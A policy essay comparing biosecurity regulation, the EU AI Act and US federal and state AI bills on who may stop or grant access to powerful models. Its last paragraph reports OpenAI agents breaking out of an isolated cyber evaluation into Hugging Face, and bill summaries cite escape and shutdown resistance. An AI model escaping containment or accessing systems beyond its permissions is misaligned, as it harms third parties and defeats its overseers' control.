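The United States already had a stricter system for the pathogens themselves. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of the most dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, it passed a law in 2002 that also covered possession and use. That law is the basis of the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the program for pathogens that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) runs it for those that threaten crops and livestock.

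A laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent. To register, it names a responsible official, specifies the agents, rooms and work, and submits plans for security, safety and emergencies. Registration lasts up to three years, and the laboratory must have it amended before adding an agent or a new kind of experiment. Any transfer to another laboratory needs prior approval. These rules apply to private companies as well as universities, and holding a listed agent without registration is a crime.

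Everyone who will have access also needs a security risk assessment. The applicant sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which checks them against criminal, immigration, terrorism and other databases. CDC or APHIS then grants or refuses access. The law requires refusal for anyone who:

- has a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or is a fugitive;
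- uses illegal drugs;
- is in the country unlawfully, or is a citizen of a state that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism and not a permanent US resident;
- has been committed to a mental institution, or a court or similar body has found them mentally incompetent or dangerous;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organisation.

Officials may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. An applicant can therefore predict most decisions from the published law, but can't do the same from OpenAI's four factors for Daybreak. The law is somewhat crude, because it bars an Iranian virologist with a spotless record and admits a malicious American with no record.

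A person who is refused has 180 days to appeal to the department that runs the programme, and a laboratory that is refused registration has 30 days. Either can then go to court. The government may show the judge secret evidence that the applicant never sees, so a person refused on suspicion has a much weaker appeal than one refused because of a mistaken criminal record. Mistaken records are probably more common than mistaken suspicions, and the applicant can correct them with documents.

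In 2024 officials denied 18 people access, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025). CDC carried out 119 of that year's 196 inspections, APHIS carried out 24, and the two did 53 together (Federal Select Agent Program). The program also issued 197 final inspection reports that year, all within its target of 30 business days. Meeting the target helps laboratories waiting for a verdict, but it doesn't show whether inspectors found the problems.

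Inspections have missed serious problems. In 2015 the Pentagon learned that Dugway Proving Ground, a registered Army laboratory in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing it was dead. A private laboratory that received a sample noticed the mistake. Background checks have limits too. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher with authorised access, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. Someone with a clean record and a good reason to handle anthrax would still pass today's database check.

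### What the registry costs research

A laboratory that wants to study a listed agent has to pay for locks, record-keeping, training and inspections, and may wait months before a new student can handle samples. Large government laboratories can spread these costs over many projects, but a small university group may study another pathogen instead. The harm to research is hard to measure because nobody counts the experiments that scientists decide not to propose.

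President Obama's 2010 order on select agents (reproduced by CustomsMobile) acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". It attributed the problem to differences in how agencies inspected and secured laboratories. Obama therefore set apart the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, now called Tier 1, so that the heaviest precautions would apply only to them.

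Officials can also shorten the list. In January 2025, APHIS removed five pathogens, including three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock and sometimes people (Federal Register (2024)). The agency did this through public rulemaking, so laboratories could see the reasons and comment on them. A registry needs such removals because officials get credit for caution when they add an agent, while few people notice the researchers who give up working on it.

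### The 2025 order and the new funding ban

The registry controls who holds a pathogen but does much less to prevent unwise experiments. The government has relied on funding to do that. A new policy was due to take effect in May 2025, and *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) had listed waiting to see how agencies applied it as one of Congress's options. On 5 May 2025, before anyone could see how they would, President Trump ordered officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and to write a replacement policy within 120 days (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025).

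*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took more than a year to produce and is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or evade vaccines. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such work, reads the policy as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

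Research that only might produce one of these outcomes goes to a single new review board. The researcher and the university first assess the risks and propose changes to keep the project out of the banned category. The board should then make a recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days. It must publish its members' names and an annual report. The White House has disclosed less about its framework on AI models. The policy provides no appeal for a scientist whose project the board rejects.

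A researcher who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, so unclear definitions put researchers' funding at risk. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the wording would cause confusion. A project may be banned or only need review depending on whether its risk of producing one of the seven outcomes counts as "substantial", and a careful scientist might avoid both kinds of project. Infectious disease experts also worried about outbreak preparedness, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

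The policy replaces a list of pathogens with a judgement about risk, which is defensible because a list would miss a dangerous virus that nobody had named yet. But the change makes a competent board essential, and the policy left little time to build one. The board was due by mid-October and most guidance by mid-November, though one passage gives agencies until January. By late November, there was no clear public sign of the board or the guidance. Meanwhile, projects that NIH had flagged in June 2025 remained suspended, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

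### The gap around private laboratories

A president can attach conditions to grants without waiting for Congress, but the conditions bind only those who take the money. The July policy extends these conditions to research the government doesn't fund. A university with any federal life-science funding must look for dangerous research in all its laboratories and report the privately funded projects each year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and is warned that refusing might count against it if it later applies for funding. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would require a statute.

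In 2022, an NIH official said Boston University should have told the agency before its researchers combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The university replied that it had no duty to do so because it had paid for the experiment itself. Boston's public health commission had approved the work. The commission regulates such experiments regardless of who funds them, as Cambridge has done since 1977.

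Trump's 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy on privately funded research, with draft legislation if they lacked the authority. A year after that deadline, a working group was still due to explore the options, according to Jones Day (2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, but the new policy, like the guidelines, would apply only as a condition of NIH support.

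The same gap appears in the rules on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to use certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that these suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, for dangerous sequences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening tools. Suppliers still decide whether to fill an order, but the government sets the standard and checks that suppliers meet it.

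A DNA supplier that sells only to private buyers can skip screening and save the expense. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to cover every supplier, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would. The companies have a commercial interest in such a law because it would impose the same costs on their cheaper rivals, but here their interest coincides with the public's. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require screening, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

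Compulsory screening would also burden legitimate researchers less than a registry. A supplier can check most orders automatically and question only the few that look dangerous, whereas the Select Agent Program investigates every person before they start work. Screening would be a poor substitute for the registry against dangers that already exist, such as a vial of anthrax, but it could cover private laboratories without making every biologist apply for a licence.

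## Laws and bills that give a public body the power to stop a model

Most AI companies, like private biology laboratories, are not bound by conditions on federal grants. No American statute lets an agency keep a dangerous model from the public in the United States, which is why the Commerce Department used an export law against Fable 5. The European Union has such a statute, and in 2026 members of Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic all proposed American laws on the subject.

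### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Commission's AI Office can put increasing pressure on a provider:

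1. It asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists has warned of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. The provider must give access to the model, including its source code if the Commission asks.
3. It can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
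4. If the provider ignores the request, or breaks its duties deliberately or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A "request" to withdraw a model is hard to refuse, because a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million for ignoring one.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". But it can request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". One would expect the harsher measure to have the stricter test, although EU courts would require either to be proportionate.

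The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in an emergency the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards. It must give its exact grounds and explain how to challenge the decision. The provider can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic far less procedural protection in June.

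These powers do little to help organisations that want a model and can't get it. The Commission can limit how Anthropic offers Mythos in Europe, but it can't make Anthropic sell the model to a hospital in Lyon. If the Commission withdrew a model the hospital already used, the hospital would struggle to challenge the decision in court, because outsiders must show that a decision addressed to someone else is of "direct and individual concern" to them.

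### State laws that require disclosure

American states have focused on disclosure by AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model they release. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The framework must describe how the company uses outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

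New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is a related law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists all three as closely related laws on frontier safety when it explains which state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting the bill would override.

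California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, relied on private certifiers instead. The state would license them to examine developers, and a certified developer would have a defence in some lawsuits over harm from its models.

None of these measures lets a state official block a release. SB 53 comes closest, though indirectly. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own published framework, so a promise in the framework to hold back a dangerous model has some legal force. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which SB 53 would not have prevented.

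### The federal proposals compared

Many of the federal proposals would go further than the states. In the table below, the row on the FRONTIER Act follows the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The other rows follow published accounts. MeriTalk covers the American AI Security Act, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers the kill switch and superintelligence bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers the Senate talks, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) covers OpenAI's blueprint, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers Anthropic's draft. A dash means the account mentions no such provision.

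| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Standard | Timing | Review | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Hearing in the department, then a federal court in Washington | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats | 30 days before release, plus a possible 30 | — | — |
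| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | — | — | — |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | The bill's definition of superintelligence | Pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | — | — |
| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | The federal government | Models judged unsafe | — | Federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
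| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; CAISI would only evaluate | "Severe risk", without a definition | Before release, by a deadline in the statute | — | Overrides laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | — | The judge decides before the model stops | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |

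Senators have also tried to pass narrower bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. In September John Kennedy, a Republican, tried this with a bill to make developers install a kill switch. The bill would have let the companies decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement might reach search engines and software doctors use to check prescriptions. At the end of the month, another Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, who vowed to keep pushing it, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

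The reach of the superintelligence bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar depends almost entirely on how it defines superintelligence. In early September the sponsors' summary described it as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance, or as being able to dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's summary of the bill as introduced lists criteria that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban might well cover models already on sale if meeting one criterion were enough, since OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rating of High for speeding up AI development, but it might not cover any existing model if all the criteria had to be met.

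### How an emergency order would work under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helped with a weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

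The secretary could stop a model on a preliminary judgement that such a risk is imminent. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step in an emergency by giving written reasons. In the order, the secretary would have to describe the danger, list the restrictions and state the conditions for ending them. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate.

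This provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the secretary would have to make a full written finding to support a final order for 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious". Congress would receive every order within three days.

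These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, because Lutnick would have had to state the conditions for restoring Fable 5. But they would not have guaranteed a faster return. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long before any judge reviewed it, unless the company argued that the law was unconstitutional. The secretary would also not have to publish a provisional order. Letting an independent judge review the evidence within days would pose little risk to the public, since the model would stay offline in the meantime.

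The word "imminent" also limits the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present even if the harm is years away. A secretary could therefore argue that any model that poses a serious, foreseeable danger qualifies. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, so a secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

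It is unclear how the bill would treat a company that says, as Anthropic did in June, that other public models can do the same thing. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favour the company. But a separate exclusion for information that anyone can find applies only if the source is not an AI model of this general kind. A court would have to decide whether dangerous help from a rival's chatbot counts as publicly available.

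The bill would also bar the rest of the government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route, and a developer could sue if someone tried. This would have been a serious obstacle to Lutnick's letter, but it might be weaker than the bill's drafters hope, because an official could give a different reason. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. A developer that fears the government would also be reluctant to sue over a private request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6.

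The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. A new under secretary for AI security could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would be exempt until Congress changed the law. The secretary of commerce alone would decide on emergency orders, with advice from the under secretary. At the Atomic Energy Commission, five Senate-confirmed commissioners shared such decisions.

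### Waiting for a government test

An emergency order usually comes after a company has finished a model and may come after the public has started using it. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the NSA examine the strongest models before release. Developers would have to hand over the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the NSA would check whether the model could launch a cyberattack or help build weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

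Gottheimer cites Mythos in arguing for compulsion. He accepted that Anthropic had cooperated quickly with the government, but wrote that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). The voluntary review that Trump set up in June depends on that kind of cooperation. Gottheimer also thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

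A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would forbid companies to release an advanced model unless they took part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the ban would cover open-source releases, which a company can't withdraw later. But a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did badly in the tests.

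### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules for AI. It proposes that Congress require that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, evaluate the most capable models once it has the staff and expertise. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the company would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI did not finish in time, the company could release the model without penalty.

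Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reads this as a duty to be tested and to disclose the results, without any power to stop a release. The company would remain liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. She also objects that granting permission automatically at the deadline would make the system weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Gottheimer's bill has such an extension, but it too allows the release if the NSA still hasn't finished.

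A deadline protects companies from an agency that never answers. OpenAI's general aversion to a single government gatekeeper is reasonable, and Khan calls it a legitimate value. But she points out that the blueprint would have Congress override state laws on the same risks before important parts of the federal system exist. For example, there is no agreed way to measure progress toward AI that improves itself, and few independent auditors are qualified to examine these companies. If Congress acted in that order, SB 53 could lose its force years before CAISI was ready to replace it.

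Khan also objects to the blueprint's plan for CAISI to develop some of its testing methods with the companies it tests. She accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods and keep the final say over them. She asks why Congress should pay to build a market of private assessors for about five companies when government staff could do the work.

Anthropic initially wanted to give the government more power than OpenAI did. According to Khan, the company proposed in June that models undergo tests like those for new aircraft, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress looks considerably narrower. The Commerce Department could act only against a near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and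 it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

The draft would require Anthropic to test its models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators, who would report to Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. But it would have protected Anthropic from the order that shut down Fable 5, because no judge had approved that order. Baker Botts, the law firm that summarised the draft, points out that the incidents leading AI companies have disclosed so far caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. The government could act on a forecast, but it would have to convince a judge that something worse than any of those incidents was about to happen.

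Requiring a judge's approval need not slow the process, because federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side first. A judge would reject a weak case before customers lost the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they would lose it first. But the threshold is high, and a judge who can't easily assess the technical evidence may hesitate to find that a model will probably kill people.

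### Release, access and the people left out

Most of these proposals concern whether a company may release or run a model. The FRONTIER Act is the clearest exception, because it would let the secretary restrict use by "particular persons or categories of persons", for particular purposes, or through particular channels of access. The secretary could leave a model available to hospitals while closing it to anonymous accounts, or stop it from writing exploits while allowing other work. This is much better than having to choose between a full shutdown and no restriction. The shutdown methods required under the AI Kill Switch Act could also include cutting off users, according to WLRN. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that the government could order a company to slow a model down as well as turn it off.

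The FRONTIER Act would not let the secretary add a user to a company's access list. If Anthropic refused a small water company, the water company would have no one to appeal to. If the secretary ordered Anthropic to stop serving water companies, only Anthropic could ask the department for a hearing. A customer like Legion LegalTech, which sued over Fable 5, could not ask for one either. The bill also sets no criteria for choosing among applicants when a company restricts a model voluntarily, which is how access to Mythos began.

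OpenAI's blueprint would let companies share a model with outside evaluators and testing partners before or during a CAISI review. Companies would be free to choose these early users, who would have no right to access. Under the president's June framework, by contrast, the government may see a model first and help choose the partners.

### Constitutional limits

Congress can let an agency make decisions, but it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court set this test in 1928, in *J. W. Hampton v. United States*, and has rarely found that a law failed it. A law with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would almost certainly meet the test. A law that let an official stop any model "in the public interest" would be easier to challenge, although courts have accepted equally broad phrases.

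The major questions doctrine is a greater problem for officials who act without a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to legislate before an agency could require approval for AI models. On that view, an old export law is a weak basis for shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users. The FRONTIER Act would supply the clear authorisation and bar courts from finding the same power in any other law that doesn't expressly mention it.

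Mark and Scher think the ordinary process for making regulations may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, after public comment. By then a company might have released several new models. This is a reason to write the emergency procedure into the statute, as Obernolte and Trahan did, so it doesn't have to wait for regulations.

Due process limits how the government takes something away. Courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and what the government needs. Mark and Scher regard the due process risk to an approval system as small, but they advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that has sold a model for months has a stronger claim than one still waiting for permission. The government can sometimes act before a hearing. In *Hodel v.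 Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close dangerous mines at once because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would have a good chance of surviving a due process challenge on the same reasoning.

Free speech law would be harder to satisfy if courts treat running a model as speech. Courts decided the encryption cases by applying the three safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, which require the government to go to court quickly and justify the restraint. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting them because the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to justify its order at a hearing in its own department, but the company would have to file the lawsuit.

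### After the November elections

The Senate talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The talks had produced no published text, and one dispute was over who would run the safety tests. In the House, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

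The Democrats then won both houses, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that were less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps to build better AI.

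The rewriting concerns the most disputed part of the bill, its limits on state laws. An early draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden some state laws for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill dropped the time limit. It also barred states from imposing "new" obligations, although Trahan's office made clear that the bill was aimed at existing laws. A federal minimum would let California keep stricter rules, but companies would then face different rules in different states, which they wanted Congress to prevent.

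Trump could veto any of these bills. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Several of the bills have Republican sponsors, so this isn't impossible, but that is a lot of Republicans to vote against their own president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members of Congress had not settled which ideas belonged in a final bill, whether it should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new committee to handle it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

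## What the cases share, where they differ, and who should decide

The columns below answer the five questions to ask of an access decision, and each row covers one decider.

| Case | Who decides, on what authority | Criteria | Reasons for those refused | Who can overturn the decision | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Claude Mythos | Anthropic, as owner | One phrase in April, detailed rules in October | None published | Anthropic | Press reports |
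| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI, as owner | Four published factors | Very few | OpenAI | OpenAI's own checks |
| Refusal of military uses | Anthropic, through its contract terms | Two published limits | Given in public | Nobody directly, but the Pentagon can buy elsewhere | Evidence in two lawsuits |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce secretary, under export law | None published | No details | The secretary, or courts on narrow grounds | Anthropic's tests, questions from Congress |
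| Customers for GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None published | None | No clear route | Press reports |
| AEC reactor licences | Commissioners, under the 1954 Act | Published regulations | Given at hearings | Courts and Congress | Lawsuits, hearings, leaks |
| AEC isotopes | AEC staff and advisers, under the 1946 Act | Published priorities and safety rules | Often a request for changes | The AEC, and courts in principle | A federal inquiry decades later |
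| Encryption exports | State, later Commerce, with NSA advice | Key length, buyer, "national security" | None with the secrecy orders of 1978 | The departments, or courts if someone sues | Researchers broke the permitted codes |
| Select-agent registry | CDC and APHIS, under a 2002 law | Listed in the law | Mostly clear from the law, though evidence can be secret | The department, then courts | Inspections, and once a recipient |
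| EU AI Act | European Commission, under the Act | Systemic risk | Exact grounds, for the provider | EU courts | Evaluations, warnings from scientists |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written, for the developer | The department, then a federal court | Hearings, reports to Congress |

The AEC's licensing system after 1954 and the select-agent registry let a refused user appeal to an outside body, but the laws and bills on AI give that right of appeal only to the developer.

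### A water company asks for a restricted model

Suppose a water company in Portugal serves 300,000 people and employs two security engineers. The company notices that someone has been probing the computers that run its pumps, and the engineers want to use a restricted model to search the control software for flaws. The company is invented, but the procedures below have all existed.

Under Glasswing in June 2026, Anthropic would have decided whether a Portuguese company got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people; Portugal has fewer than 11 million. Since October, the company has been able to apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in about two days. To test its own control system by attacking it, the company would probably need Specialized Access, and the US government would also review the application.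 If refused, it could reapply to Anthropic after seven days or buy a security product that runs the model in the background.

To get on the White House list, the water company would need an AI company to propose it and US officials to accept it. In July, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that the government had not released the procedures or standards. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question. When Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5 in June, he approved only American organisations. The water company couldn't sue under the president's order and might never learn who had turned it down. It could ask the Portuguese government to raise the matter with Washington, but a small country can't do that for every utility.

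Under the AEC's 1947 isotope rules, the State Department would first have had to approve Portugal. The water company would then have described its equipment, safety arrangements and intended use, and AEC staff would have decided whether to approve the request. The company would have had to report every six months and let qualified foreign scientists ask about the work. Such openness suited cancer research, but it would be reckless for a list of flaws in a water system. If refused, the company could have revised its proposal or waited for Canada to offer the same thing.

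A registry like the Select Agent Program, if it accepted foreign applicants, would give the company the strongest rights. The agency could refuse only for a reason listed in the law, and the company could appeal within 30 days and then go to court. But both engineers would need background checks, and FBI databases contain little about people who have always lived in Lisbon, so the Portuguese police would have to help. Whoever was probing the pumps might finish before the checks were complete.

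None of these procedures gives Portuguese voters a say. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that allies recognise one another's security evaluations of models. If they also recognised one another's evaluations of customers, a Portuguese agency that already inspects the water company could vouch for it.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

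The isotope rules fit this request fairly well, but many writers consider nuclear history a poor guide to AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the differences outweigh the similarities. States controlled nuclear technology, whereas in 2023 firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. A country can run a power reactor without the bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing that a weapon requires, but no such line separates a helpful model from a harmful one.

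AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no ingredient as scarce as plutonium or enriched uranium. A bomb requires one of them, so the countries that have them can decide who else gets them. AI's closest equivalent is advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken many to China, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

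These are good objections to an international agency that tries to stop AI from spreading, but they apply less to a decision about who may use a hosted model. Anthropic can cut off the water company's access, whereas the AEC could not take back its radioactive iron once it had reached Norway. In this respect, a hosted model is easier to control than an isotope, until someone steals the model file or a rival publishes an equivalent. The isotope embargo that Strauss wanted had the same weakness.

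Private ownership and general use make AI models harder to regulate than isotopes or reactors. The AEC owned the isotopes and could threaten to end Tracerlab's supply, while a regulator of AI would have to work through companies that know their models better than it does. A reactor licence also covers one activity, but a lawyer and a burglar may use the same model. Licensing every chatbot user would be impractical, so a regulator would have to control access to particular functions, such as writing exploits, as the companies' own access tiers already do.

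*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Commonly acknowledged differences are that AI is intangible, develops faster than nuclear technology and belongs mostly to private firms. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it provides concepts and warnings about what fails, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, so her sample probably underrepresents writers who reject it.

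One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. A study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Portugal is an ally, but its government might have a similar suspicion about a list of approved users that the US government draws up in private.

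Hatz found the most optimism in the works on domestic safety. Several of them propose a single outside body to oversee developers, and one would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. The AEC was secretive and biased towards building reactors, which supports outside oversight for reasons unrelated to uranium. But a government can no longer expect to control the technology by owning the supply.

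### Leaving the choice to companies

A company's engineers work with a model for months before anyone else sees it, and they can close an account in minutes. The US government has far less capacity. Rasser puts the staff of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. Companies have also held models back when no law required it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra.

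Several incidents in 2026 weakened the argument that developers know their own models best. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

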